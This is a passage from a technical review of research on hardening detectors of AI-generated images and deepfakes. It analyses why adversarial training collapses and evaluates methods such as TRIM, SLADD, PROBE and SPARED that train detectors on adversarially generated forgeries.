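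Detectors with 50% accuracy can also fail in different ways. A detector that gives every image the same label scores 50% on a balanced test, with or without an attack, and the PGD-trained CNNSpot comes close to this. The TRADES version scores 50.1% on clean images but 6.5% under PGD, so its output still depends on the input. Its scores probably lie close to the threshold, where a small perturbation can change the label.

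The training logs fit this reading. With PGD training, the loss hovered around 0.69, or ln 2, which is the loss of a model that gives every image a score of 0.5. With TRADES, the loss sometimes fell slightly, but validation results didn't improve and early stopping ended the runs.

*Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (Diao, Zhai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the FPBA attack, reports the same failure for CNNSpot and UnivFD. The two papers share three authors, and their figures for these runs agree apart from rounding, so this isn't a replication. Diao and colleagues also tried heavier use of blur and JPEG compression in training as a defence. This weakened most attacks somewhat, but all five still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

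### The mutual-information account

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Z be the network's internal features for a clean image, Y the label and ΔZ the shift that an attack causes, so that the attacked image has features Z̃ = Z + ΔZ. They derive

$$I(\tilde Z;Y)\;\approx\; I(Z;Y)+I(\Delta Z;Y\mid Z)$$

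The left side is the information that the attacked features contain about the label, which adversarial training tries to increase. The right side contains the information in the clean features and the information that the shift adds. Zhang and colleagues argue that these last two terms compete, and that in detectors, trying to secure one destroys the other.

As a control, they trained the same type of network, a ResNet-50, to tell dogs from cats. The term for the shift stayed low in both tasks, but the term for the clean features stayed near zero only in the detection task. This makes a programming error or a general problem with two-class tasks an unlikely cause. In networks trained without attacks, PGD also moved the features further in the detection task than in the dog-and-cat task, even with small budgets.

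The measurements are less informative about the cause of the collapse than they look. Zhang and colleagues estimate I(Z;Y) as the entropy of the labels minus the cross-entropy loss. With equal numbers of real and fake images, the entropy is ln 2, so a loss stuck at ln 2 always gives an estimate of zero, and the flat curve adds no information beyond the loss itself. They estimate the term for the shift as the loss on clean images minus the loss on attacked images. This estimate is negative whenever an attack raises the loss, although true conditional mutual information can't be negative.

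The proof also has a gap. The right-hand side is exactly the information in the pair (Z, ΔZ), and Zhang and colleagues assume that the sum Z + ΔZ preserves all of it, which needn't be true. Suppose that Z is +1 for fakes and −1 for real images, and that the attack adds the opposite value. The attacked feature is then always 0 and reveals nothing about the label, yet the right-hand side is still one full bit. The approximation can therefore fail badly just when an attack succeeds. This leaves only a description of the collapse, which is that the features no longer separate real from fake after adversarial training.

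Diao and colleagues suggest, more concretely, that detectors come to rely on low-level artefacts early in training, and that these brittle cues fail as soon as the attack targets them. They attribute this to an "intrinsic data imbalance", which can't mean unequal numbers of real and fake images, since both training sets were balanced. The brittle-cue explanation doesn't depend on the imbalance, and the linear example shows how it could work.

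### When the attack can erase the trace

In that example, fakes carry a faint pattern of one brightness level and real images carry its negative. An attacker who may change every pixel by one level can cancel the pattern in both, leaving only noise. The detector then sees the same kind of image under either label. If it gives such an image the probability p of being fake, its average loss is

$$\tfrac12(-\ln p)+\tfrac12\big(-\ln(1-p)\big)\;\ge\;\ln 2,$$

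with equality only at p = 0.5. The best robust detector is undecided about everything, and its loss is the value at which PGD training got stuck. In such a case the training has worked, in the sense that it has found the optimum of a problem with no useful solution.

With a smaller budget, which lets the attacker change each pixel by only half a level, the best linear detector still classifies 95% of attacked images correctly. At nine tenths of a level, that drops to 63%. In a related result for linear models in general, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that above some budget the best classifier is a constant one.

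This account fits the dog-and-cat control, since a change of 8 levels can't remove an animal's outline. Applying it to CNNSpot or NPR is an inference, because nobody seems to have measured how large the traces these detectors use are. Some indirect support comes from PGD with a budget of only 1/255, which cut all four ordinary detectors to less than 1% accuracy on both datasets. The evidence they rely on is extremely fragile, though training could still lead a detector to use sturdier evidence.

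The same reasoning may explain UnivFD's odd result with TRADES. Suppose the attacker can make each class look exactly like the other, which takes two levels in the linear example. If the detector gives the correct label a probability p on clean images, the TRADES loss is

$$-\ln p+\beta\,(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.5 the penalty is flat, while the clean loss still falls as p rises, so the optimum lies slightly above 0.5, at about 0.52 when β = 6. A detector like this is right about nearly every clean image and wrong about nearly every attacked one, which resembles the 95.49% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack that Zhang and colleagues measured. Another possible cause is that UnivFD normally keeps CLIP frozen and trains only the linear layer, which can do little to correct for changes an attack makes to CLIP's features.

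### Or the optimiser gets stuck

The budget account is hard to reconcile with the results for smaller budgets. Zhang and colleagues repeated the PGD training of CNNSpot on ProGAN at 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255, and clean accuracy was between 50.7% and 50.9% each time. If erased traces were the only cause, a change of one brightness level would have to remove every usable difference between ProGAN images and photographs. That is hard to believe, because ProGAN is an early generator that also makes larger mistakes. One would expect accuracy to recover at least partly as the budget shrinks.

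Adversarial training can collapse even when a robust solution exists. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that large perturbation budgets make it harder for a network to move away from its random starting weights, and that some runs end with a classifier that gives the same output for every image. They address this by starting with a small budget and raising it during training.

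Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, tested whether such failures occur because the optimiser fails or because the task is impossible. On handwritten digits, adversarial training stopped working once the allowed perturbation exceeded about 0.35 of the full brightness range. But when they took a network already trained to resist perturbations of 0.3 and trained it for five more passes at 0.4, it classified 90% of images attacked at 0.4 correctly. Starting from an ordinarily trained network didn't help.

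No published work seems to have tested either remedy on a detector of AI-generated images. Marchiori and colleagues got their best results with a growing budget, but on everyday photographs. If CNNSpot kept its accuracy as the budget rose slowly to 2/255, the collapse was largely an optimisation failure. If it lost its accuracy at a much smaller budget, that would suggest the size of the trace is the cause.

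Any such fix would need testing with a strong attack. Shaeiri and colleagues also trained networks that appeared to resist budgets of 0.5 or more, where an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on such images, so the attack must have missed inputs that would have fooled the network.

### Success on faces

Sun, Zhan and colleagues report that adversarial training works (*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, 2025). They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on three collections of real faces (CelebA, LFW and Selfie) and two of generated faces (SFHQ and SDFace). Without adversarial training, PGD attacks reduced both networks' accuracy to 0% on every collection. With it, the ResNet-50 classified between 70.77% and 99.98% of attacked images correctly, depending on the collection. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed above 99%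 except on SDFace, where it fell to 82.53%.

Sun and colleagues don't state their attack budget, so a weaker attack might explain why their results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. Their loss also weighted clean and attacked images equally. Including clean images wouldn't by itself prevent a collapse if the attacker could make each class look like the other, because the combined loss, −ln p − ln(1 − p), would again be lowest at p = 0.5.

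Differences between the datasets may also explain the collapse. The real and generated faces came from different collections, which probably differ in framing, lighting and background. Sun and colleagues saved all the images as JPEG files of the same quality and cropped them to the same size, but most of these differences would remain. Like the brightness difference in the earlier example, they could survive an attack that erases the traces of generation.

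Their tests on unfamiliar collections suggest that this happened. The table shows clean accuracy before and after adversarial training for the ResNet-50 trained on only one real and one generated collection.

| Unfamiliar collection | Correct label | Trained on LFW and SFHQ | Trained on CelebA and SDFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | real | 94.4 → 1.6 | – |
| LFW | real | – | 100.0 → 96.0 |
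| Selfie | real | 41.4 → 11.1 | 28.8 → 92.0 |
| SFHQ | fake | – | 100.0 → 1.5 |
| SDFace | fake | 86.9 → 99.4 | – |

The detector called almost every unfamiliar face fake after adversarial training on LFW and SFHQ, but almost every one real after adversarial training on CelebA and SDFace. A network that has learned to tell two collections apart would be expected to behave this way. Sun and colleagues count the rise in accuracy on attacked SDFace images from 0% to 64.5% as better generalisation, but a detector that labels nearly everything new as fake would improve there anyway.

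When Sun and colleagues moved to non-face images, adversarial training failed. On a set based on ImageNet, it lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 99.28% to 67.62%, and accuracy under attack was also 67.62%. They confirm that the detector gave every image the same answer. This is the best independent evidence for the collapse. Their other non-face result is unusable because all four ResNet-50 figures for the Artifact dataset match those for LFW in one of the face experiments, presumably through a copying error.

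They attribute the failure to the variety of objects, lighting and backgrounds in non-face images. Variety alone can't explain it, since photos of dogs and cats also vary a lot and Zhang and colleagues didn't see a collapse there. It may matter when combined with weak traces. If real and generated images both show a thousand kinds of object, it is harder to find coarse differences between the two classes, which are most of what a robust detector can use.

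Sun and colleagues also recommend DIRE, which rebuilds each image with a diffusion model and classifies the difference between the original and the copy. When trained on all five face collections, DIRE kept between 39% and nearly 100% accuracy under their attack, even without adversarial training. When it was trained only on LFW and SFHQ, its accuracy on attacked CelebA images fell to 0.83%. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested DIRE and two similar detectors with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, and accuracy fell to nearly 0% on images from all four generators. Sun and colleagues' attack may have been too weak, because in their training algorithm it feeds the image straight to the classifier and skips the reconstruction, so it doesn't target the complete detector.

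After adversarial training, DIRE scored 57.04% on clean Artifact images and 99.40% on attacked ones. If those figures are correct, the attack made the images much easier to classify, which suggests that the detector was using the perturbation to predict the label.

Weak attacks can also make ordinary detectors look more robust than they are. Diao and colleagues attacked an undefended CNNSpot with full access to its weights. An iterative attack that started from the original image succeeded 52.1% of the time, PGD with a random starting point 78.3%, and FPBA 98.9%. Most gradients were close to zero in the attack without the random start, which Diao and colleagues took as a sign of gradient masking.

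### Robust CLIP features

Another way to avoid the collapse is to build the detector on a model that has already been adversarially trained. Mavali and colleagues replaced the ordinary CLIP in UnivFD with RobustCLIP, a version fine-tuned so that small perturbations barely change its features. They froze RobustCLIP and trained only the linear layer, on unattacked images from GenImage. They tried two versions of RobustCLIP, trained with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

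Both versions resisted attacks fairly well. When the attacker combined the gradients of three other detectors, AUC was 75.8% for the 2/255 version and 78.1% for the 4/255 version, compared with 0.0% for the original UnivFD. Against the strongest attack, which also resizes the image at random while searching for a perturbation, the paper's table lists 60.5% and 72.2%, but its text lists 68.9% and 75.7%. On clean images, AUC fell from 91.4% for the original to 88.3% for the 2/255 version and 84.4% for the 4/255 version.

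Zhang and colleagues tested the same design and found that it resisted C&W, an attack that keeps the overall size of the change to the image small, but not PGD or AutoAttack. On ProGAN, the 2/255 version had an accuracy of 80.96% on clean images, 76.63% under C&W and 3.36% under PGD. On GenImage, the corresponding figures were 79.8%, 74.97% and 11.21%.

All the attacks in both studies except C&W had a budget of 8/255, two to four times the budget used to train the RobustCLIP networks. The attacker's access is the most plausible reason PGD did so much more damage in one study than in the other. Zhang and colleagues used the gradients of the hardened detector itself, while Mavali and colleagues assumed an attacker without access to it, who crafts examples on other models and hopes that they transfer. Different test images may also account for some of the gap, but pretraining can't, because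 the networks were of the same kind. The results from Mavali and colleagues show that robust features make transferred attacks much less effective, which is valuable in practice, but they are little evidence of how well a detector would resist an attacker who has its weights.

In the results of Zhang and colleagues, the 2/255 and 4/255 versions have identical clean accuracy on both datasets, and identical accuracy under PGD on ProGAN, to two decimal places. This calls for caution because it would be a strange coincidence for two different networks.

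Neither study reports a white-box attack limited to the budget used to train the features. That test would help settle why detectors collapse. An accuracy of about 80% on clean images shows that the hardened features still carry some evidence that an image was generated, though less than ordinary CLIP, which reached 98.76% on ProGAN. If that evidence survived a white-box attack at 2/255, the task would be at least partly solvable at a budget where CNNSpot learned nothing, and a larger share of the collapse could be attributed to the optimiser.

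### Reversing the label instead of retraining

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors need something other than adversarial training. Their replacement, TRIM, is the defence described earlier that reverses labels according to the entropy of the detector's output:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

For CNNSpot, TRIM treats entropy values between 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.1 as normal. An entropy of 0.1 corresponds to about 98% confidence, so TRIM reverses the label whenever CNNSpot's confidence is lower than that. It also reverses the label when the detector's predicted probability of error is below roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

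With TRIM, CNNSpot scored 100% on ProGAN images attacked with PGD and 98.9% on clean images. A defence that scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones is probably using the attack to infer the label. PGD pushes the detector's output away from the correct label. Without the defence, CNNSpot misclassified every attacked image, so a defence could get them all right by reversing CNNSpot's answers.

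Tests on unfamiliar generators show this more clearly. A CNNSpot detector trained on ProGAN and equipped with TRIM had 54.81% accuracy on clean GenImage images, barely above chance, but 100% on attacked ones. It recovers the label that the test program supplied to the attack, though it can't recognise most of these fakes when they are clean. A forger has no reason to attack a fake that already passes as real, so the detector would miss it.

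The two adaptive attacks target only the entropy rule. One is PGD at 1/255, and the other stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. TRIM's accuracy against them ranged from 57.75% to 99.41%, with the lowest results for UnivFD on GenImage.

TRIM's second stage, which compares the outputs for the original image and an altered copy, looks feasible to attack. For FreqNet and NPR, the only alteration is mirroring, which involves no randomness, so an attack could optimise for the original and the mirrored copy together. Zhang and colleagues don't report such an attack, so the adaptive results are an upper limit on TRIM's robustness. Even AutoAttack, which isn't tailored to TRIM, cut TRIM's accuracy for FreqNet on GenImage to 48.03%.

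## Does it help to train on new forgeries made to fool the detector?

In the published comparisons, detectors trained on forgeries chosen or generated to fool them recognised unfamiliar fakes better than detectors trained on ordinary or randomly chosen forgeries. The advantage was 5.3 points of AUC for face forgeries in 2022 and 8.5 points of balanced accuracy for AI-generated images in 2026. The reason is less clear, and the face-forgery detectors may mainly have become better at finding blending edges.

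### From perturbing pixels to searching over forgeries

The pixel attacks described so far, including adversarial blur, alter an image that is already in the training set. They can hide a trace of forgery, but they rarely create the traces that a different forgery tool would leave. A developer can instead search over ways of making a fake:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{real}}\Big[L(\theta,x,\text{real})+\max_{c\in C}L\big(\theta,F(x,c),\text{fake}\big)\Big]$$

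Here c is a recipe for a forgery, C is the set of available recipes, and F applies the recipe to a real image x. The result can differ from x by far more than 8 brightness levels. Searching over recipes is harder than searching over pixel changes, because a choice such as "replace the mouth" has no gradient to follow.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning of Adversarial Example*, built such a search for faces. Their method, SLADD, trains a detector and a second network, the synthesiser, which receives a real face and a reference face from the training fakes. The synthesiser first picks one of ten facial regions, made up of the eyes, nose, mouth and their combinations. It then picks a way of blending that region of the reference into the real face. Alpha blending pastes it in through a soft mask, Poisson blending matches the brightness gradients at the seam, and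 mixup takes a weighted average. A fourth option leaves the real face alone. For mixup, the synthesiser also sets the blending ratio A:

$$I_a = I_p + A\cdot M\odot(I_f-I_p)$$

I_p is the real face, I_f the reference and M the mask, whose outline the program randomly deforms and blurs.

The detector has to label the result real or fake and also reconstruct the recipe. It predicts a coarse map of the forged region, the blending type and, for mixup, the ratio. The total loss is

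$$L = L_{\text{main}}+0.1\,L_{\text{region}}+0.05\,L_{\text{type}}+0.1\,L_{\text{ratio}}$$

The detector's weights change to lower this loss and the synthesiser's weights change to raise it. Because the region and blending type are random draws, the gradient can't pass through them. Chen and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a method that learns from the outcomes of random choices:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G+\eta\,\bar L\;\nabla_{\theta_G}\log p(\text{region},\text{type})$$

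θ_G stands for the synthesiser's weights, η for the learning rate, p for the probability it gave to the choices it made, and L̄ for the detector's average loss on the batch. The second factor is averaged over the choices in the batch. Choices followed by a high loss gain more probability than choices followed by a low one. The signal is noisy, since every choice in a batch gets credit for the same average.

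The synthesiser's reward doesn't quite match the stated aim. It includes the three extra losses, so the synthesiser can score well with forgeries that are hard to describe but easy to detect. The ratio is also a weak point, because at A = 0 mixup returns the real face unchanged with the label "fake". That would be the most damaging choice and would teach the detector nothing useful. The published update covers only the region and the blending type, so it doesn't directly train the synthesiser to choose that ratio.

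### Adversarial or random selection?

Chen and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of the four forgery methods in FaceForensics++ and tested each one on three other datasets, Celeb-DF, DFDC and DeeperForensics. The table gives AUC averaged over the twelve combinations of forgery method and test dataset.

| New forgeries in training | Detector predicts the recipe | Average AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
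| None | no | 66.9 |
| Adversarially chosen | no | 70.9 |
| Randomly chosen | yes | 71.6 |
| Adversarially chosen | yes | 76.9 |

The last two rows differ only in adversarial selection, which adds 5.3 points. It helped in all twelve combinations, by between 0.4 and 10 points, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one dataset. The table has no row for random forgeries without the extra predictions, so the 4-point rise from the first row to the second could come from the adversary or simply from training on new forgeries.

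The set of options to choose from also mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced the blends with sixteen general image operations, such as rotation, adversarial selection did about as well as random selection (71.1% versus 71.0%).

SLADD may improve the detector because its synthesiser adapts to the detector's changing weaknesses. It may instead help because the synthesiser finds a good mixture of regions and blending types, which a developer could have used from the start. Training a detector on the synthesiser's average mixture of choices, in random order, would distinguish these explanations, but the reported ablations don't include this test.

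### From SLADD to a learned curriculum

Later searches for training forgeries moved away from aiming only to fool the detector. *Fake It till You Make It* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2024) trains a small policy network to choose among three kinds of blend: two people's faces, a face and an altered copy of itself (a self-blended image), or two frames of the same video. Training updates the policy to lower the detector's loss on altered validation images, whereas SLADD trains its synthesiser to raise the loss.

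This policy also beat fixed probabilities. Average AUC on four unfamiliar datasets rose from 85.08% to 88.44% when all the training fakes were blends, and from 90.29% to 92.36% when training began with the dataset's own fakes and gradually replaced them with blends. The usefulness of a choice of forgeries therefore can't depend only on how difficult they are for the current detector. The policy came to favour blends of two frames, which were also the best of the three types when used alone, at 86.67%. That suggests some of the gain came from finding the best type.

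In *Improving Deepfake Detection with Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Data Augmentation*, Chou, Yu and colleagues (2026) again rewarded fooling the detector, but as one part of a larger reward. Their policy chooses among seven operations: the four methods in FaceForensics++, self-blended images and two techniques that work on the frequency spectrum. The reward initially gives a weight of 0.6 to confident, correct predictions, 0.2 to improvement in validation AUC, and only 0.1 each to fooling the detector and to a penalty on abrupt changes of policy. These weights change during training. The method also alters smaller parts of the face over time and penalises features that work only under some of the policies.

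An EfficientNet trained this way averaged 85.04% AUC on five datasets it had not been trained on, compared with 83.07% for the best single operation, FreqBlender, and 78.21% without synthetic forgeries. With a ResNet-50, the full method did worse than FreqBlender alone (79.08% versus 80.85%). Chou and colleagues suggest that this network is too weak at extracting features to benefit.

In the main ablation, adding the learned policy to the gradual schedule raised AUC on Celeb-DF from 76.34% to 81.37%. The comparison removes the entire policy, so the gain could have come from the other rewards rather than the deception reward, and choosing at random among the seven operations might have worked as well. The deception term is also an odd way to measure whether the detector is fooled. It averages the detector's internal features over all seven altered versions of a face and scores the average,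 which may not correspond to any image the detector will receive.

SLADD's lead over a well-trained baseline may have been small. Trained on all of FaceForensics++, SLADD reached 79.7% on Celeb-DF, against 65.3% for an ordinary Xception in the same table. But Chou and colleagues list an ordinary Xception at 77.94% on the first version of Celeb-DF, which appears to be the one Chen and colleagues used. Data preparation differs between the two papers, however.

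### Better at detecting forgeries, or at finding seams?

All of SLADD's new forgeries are blends, and most of the videos used to test face-forgery detectors contain blended faces too. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best recent single-frame detectors generalise largely because they find the seams that blending leaves.

Yermakov and colleagues took detectors trained on FaceForensics++ and replaced the fakes in nine test sets with self-blended images, which contain no output from a generative model. Two of the detectors separated these from real images with an average AUC above 97%, although neither had trained on self-blends. In another test, the researchers brightened real faces by 10% and pasted them back with a sharp edge. GenD, one of the same detectors, distinguished these pictures from real ones with an AUC above 96%. When the edge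 was blurred, the brightness had to change by about 60% for GenD to do as well.

They also retrained a detector with self-blended images added to the training set, labelled either "fake" or "real". Average AUC on fifteen datasets was 89.3% without these images, 91.1% when they were labelled "fake" and 82.8% when they were labelled "real". Training the detector to ignore blending seams therefore lowered its average AUC by 6.5 points. It evidently still had other cues, since 82.8% is far above chance.

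SLADD's synthesiser could be effective because it trains the detector to find subtler seams in more places. This would improve results on the cross-dataset tests, since a seam is a trace of forgery in a face swap. Relying on seams becomes a shortcut when the image is a wholly generated portrait, which has no seam, or a genuine photograph that someone has retouched. Chen and colleagues did not test either kind of image.

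Detectors may be able to learn to use seams without an adversarial search. In the same study, Yermakov and colleagues replaced the fakes in existing training sets with self-blends of the real images, with no adversary choosing the blends. Average cross-dataset AUC rose from 81.5% to 91.7% for one training set and from 67.6% to 90.0% for another.

### Steering an image generator

For fully generated images, the adversary has to change the generator. *Where Detectors Fail* does this with its PROBE method, which uses the detector's score to steer a diffusion model. Abdullah and colleagues had steered StyleCLIP similarly to test resistance to attack, whereas PROBE aims to improve detection of ordinary fakes from unseen generators.

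The main experiment starts with a ResNet-50 trained on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage. The detector stays fixed while the generator, also Stable Diffusion 1.4, learns to fool it. The generator's original weights stay fixed too. PROBE trains only low-rank adapters, small additions to the network's attention layers. If W is a large weight matrix, an adapter replaces it with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. The adapters change to minimise

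$$\mathbb{E}_{z,c}\Big[-\ln\big(1-D(G'(z,c))\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\gamma(G'(z,c))-\gamma(G(z,c))\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

G is the original generator, G′ the adapted one, z the starting noise, c a caption and D the detector's probability that the image is fake. The first term is about 4.6 when D is 0.99 and close to zero when D is close to zero. The second term, a perceptual penalty, uses the features γ of an image-recognition network to compare the adapted generator's image with the original generator's image for the same noise and caption. Without this penalty, the generator could fool the detector with images that no longer look realistic.

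Generating each image takes 35 denoising steps, and backpropagating through all of them would need too much memory, so PROBE computes updates from a small sample of the steps and treats the input to each one as fixed. It goes through 20,000 captions once and saves the images as it generates them, so the early ones are close to ordinary output and the later ones reflect more steering. The researchers then fine-tune the detector on these images and an equal number of real photographs with corresponding captions, mixed half and half with the original training data.

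### The matched comparison

The most informative experiment compares PROBE with three other ways of adding images to the same detector's training data. The first adds ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images made from the same captions. The second perturbs the pixels of such images with PGD. The third applies PGD to the diffusion model's latent variables, the compressed representation it turns into a picture. The table gives balanced accuracy on unperturbed images.

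| Added training images | GenImage | Chameleon | SynthWildX | WildRF | AIGI-Bench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 62.9 |
| Ordinary samples | 73.7 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 73.1 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| Pixel-level PGD | 77.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 71.5 | 65.7 | 70.6 |
| Latent-level PGD | 74.8 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 77.1 | 63.4 | 70.2 |
| PROBE | 78.4 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 81.3 | 70.4 | 76.0 |

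PROBE scored highest on all five benchmarks, the last four of which contain images collected online. Training on ordinary samples gives about a third of PROBE's 13.1-point gain, and the steering adds the other 8.5 points. Pixel-level PGD beat ordinary samples by 3.1 points on average but did worse than them on WildRF.

This is stronger evidence than the 2021 comparison of adversarial blur with conventional augmentation. The baseline detector had already trained with blur up to 3 pixels wide, JPEG quality down to 50, strong noise and random resizing, so PROBE wasn't making up for a lack of basic augmentation. Computation also increased only modestly, from about 20 GPU-hours for 20,000 ordinary images to about 25 for the same number of steered ones.

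The size of the gain is uncertain. The new real photographs could help on their own, and the paper doesn't say whether the other three methods also received them. It also describes checking balanced accuracy "on all datasets" after each pass to decide when to stop training. If those datasets included the test benchmarks, the scores are somewhat too high, and the inflation may differ between methods. A further control would be to give the generator random adapters of the same size, which would vary its output without using the detector.

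Realism helps, but PROBE keeps most of its gain without it. Averaged over seven benchmarks, balanced accuracy rose from 63.5% to 78.1% with the chosen perceptual penalty (λ = 1), which keeps the fakes realistic. With no penalty, a measure of image quality fell from 4.37 to 0.01, but accuracy still reached 74.7%, more than three quarters of the gain. Other penalties gave between 75.9% and 77.1%, with no clear trend, so differences of about a point may be noise.

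### Where PROBE stops helping

With the ResNet-50, PROBE worked best on generators related to Stable Diffusion and on several recent commercial ones. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 93.9% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 54.5% to 90.2% on DALL·E 3. It stayed near chance on BigGAN, an older generator of a different type (50.0% to 49.4%), on DALL·E 2 (49.0% to 48.3%), and on Adobe's Firefly in one benchmark (49.0% to 46.9%).

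BigGAN images have a grid-like frequency spectrum and cluster apart from the PROBE samples in the detector's features. Midjourney, FLUX and DALL·E 3 images overlap with those samples much more. This fits the explanation that steering one generator reveals weaknesses that similar generators share but can't supply traces that the steered generator never produces.

A stronger detector reduces the problem. The researchers repeated the experiment with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a training set of reconstructed photographs. PROBE raised the detector's average accuracy from 87.4% to 93.9%, and its accuracy on BigGAN from 80.2% to 95.0%. Much of the BigGAN result is due to the network and its training data, since the ordinary DINOv2 detector already did well there. Accuracy on FLUX remained low, at 66.8%.

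Repeating the search against the updated ResNet-50 added little. The first round raised the seven-benchmark average by 14.6 points, the second by 1.3 and the third by 0.7. The researchers think that later rounds mostly revisit the same variations. Using several generators seems to work better than adding rounds. With a set of the same size drawn from three Stable Diffusion models, the detector reached 80.2% in a single round, slightly more than after three rounds with one model.

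### Perturbed real videos labelled fake

In standard adversarial training, a perturbed real video keeps the label "real". *Improving Generalization in Deepfake Detection via Augmentation with Recurrent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead attacks real videos to create new "deepfakes", keeps them as realistic as possible, and trains the detector to distinguish them from the originals. The attack continues during training, and the method uses only real footage. The paper reports better generalisation to unseen datasets.

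Training a detector to label perturbed real footage "fake" might help it catch fakes that a forger has perturbed. But it also makes genuine footage easier to discredit, as does training on attacked fakes alone.

The original and the attacked copy show the same person doing the same thing, so this training teaches the detector to look for the alteration itself. Whether that is useful depends on what the alteration looks like. Self-blended images are also altered real images labeled "fake", and they work well because their seams resemble those in face swaps. An adversarial perturbation is not designed to resemble the traces of a forgery tool, though it may happen to disturb the same fine textures that such a tool does.

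The closer an attacked copy is to the original video, the harder it is to detect, but the less accurate the label "fake" becomes. At the extreme, the hardest "fake" is identical to the real video, as with SLADD's mixup ratio of zero. A detector trained on fakes too close to the originals would start to reject genuine videos.

Good cross-dataset results can't come from the shortcut of recognising one particular attack, because the fakes in those tests contain no adversarial perturbations. They could still come from a broader rule, such as "any sign of extra processing means fake". Forgery tools usually resample, blend and re-encode a video, so this rule could work on many deepfake datasets and still fail on genuine footage that someone has compressed, filtered or edited. Measuring how often the detector correctly labels such footage as real would expose the problem. Training a second detector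 on real videos with random noise of the same strength, also labelled fake, would show whether adversarial perturbations help more than random ones.

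## What stops adversarially generated fakes from teaching new shortcuts?

An adversary rewarded only for fooling the detector can succeed by leaving the photograph almost unchanged. *SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by rewarding an image editor only for edits that make a requested change. Without this requirement, the detector ended up worse than before the round of adversarial training. The method also pairs every fake with the photograph it came from, and removing the pairing lost most of the detector's gain from the round. Pairing eliminates many accidental differences between real and fake training data, such as file format and subject matter, but it doesn't remove the traces of the editing software.

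### Two rewards and alternating rounds

The detector in SPARED is Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that accepts images as well as text. It writes out its reasoning about an image and then answers "real" or "fake". Bao and colleagues first fine-tune it on worked examples to teach it the format, then train it by reinforcement learning. For each image x with correct label y, the detector produces several responses, and a response with verdict ŷ earns

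$$r_D=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training raises the probability of responses whose reward is above the group's average. The reasoning itself isn't rewarded, so the detector can't increase its reward by imitating the wording of a good explanation.

The adversary is Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction. The current detector judges both the original photograph and the edited copy. The fooling reward, r_det, is 0 if it labels both correctly and 1 if it gets either wrong. A separate model, PaCo, scores from 0 to 1 how faithfully the edit follows the instruction, and the editor's final reward is

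$$r_A=g\cdot r_{\text{det}}$$

where g is 1 for a PaCo score of 0.7 or more and 0 for a lower one. An edit that fools the detector but ignores the instruction therefore earns nothing. PROBE's perceptual penalty keeps fakes from changing too much, whereas this check makes sure that they change enough.

The fooling reward has a weakness when the detector wrongly calls an original photograph fake. The editor can't alter the original, so every faithful edit of it earns the full reward, however obvious the edit is. Bao and colleagues intended this to steer training towards the detector's errors on real photographs. But every round uses the same set of photographs, so the editor can't select the ones the detector gets wrong.

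The detector and the editor train in turns. The detector first trains on edits from the released editor, before any adversarial training. The editor then trains against a frozen copy of this detector and re-edits the same photographs, and the detector trains on the new pairs. Repeating both steps once more produces the final detector. Bao and colleagues also removed any training photograph that closely matched an image in their test sets.

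### What each safeguard contributes

The main test, DeepfakeJudge-Detect, contains real photographs, fully generated images and locally edited photographs. AnomReason-Deepfake tests whether a detector notices implausible content in realistic generated images. All the variants in the table start from the detector after its first round. The figures are percentages.

| Further training | DeepfakeJudge-Detect, accuracy | Real recall | Fake recall | AnomReason-Deepfake, accuracy |
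| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.1 | 59.3 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| One full adversarial round | 76.0 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 87.6 |
| Two full adversarial rounds | 79.5 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| Longer training on the old pairs | 74.3 | – | – | 88.0 |
| Fresh photographs, untrained editor | 73.7 | – | – | 86.8 |
| One round, unpaired real photographs | 73.2 | – | – | 85.2 |
| One round, no edit check | 66.7 | 38.2 | 95.1 | 81.1 |

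Variants with longer training and fresh photographs test whether the adversary matters. They had 4.7 and 7.1 times the training budget, apparently relative to a single round, and the larger budget exceeded that of the whole adversarial schedule. Neither came close to 79.5%. On AnomReason-Deepfake, however, longer training did slightly better than one adversarial round, and the adversarial method took a clear lead only after the second round.

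In the unpaired variant, the fakes and the budget stayed the same, but the real photographs came from other sources. The detector gained 1.1 points instead of 3.9. Bao and colleagues conclude that it spent part of its training learning where the photographs came from. They report one figure per variant and don't say how much results varied between runs, so chance could account for some of this 2.8-point gap. The drop without the edit check is much larger, so chance is less likely to explain it.

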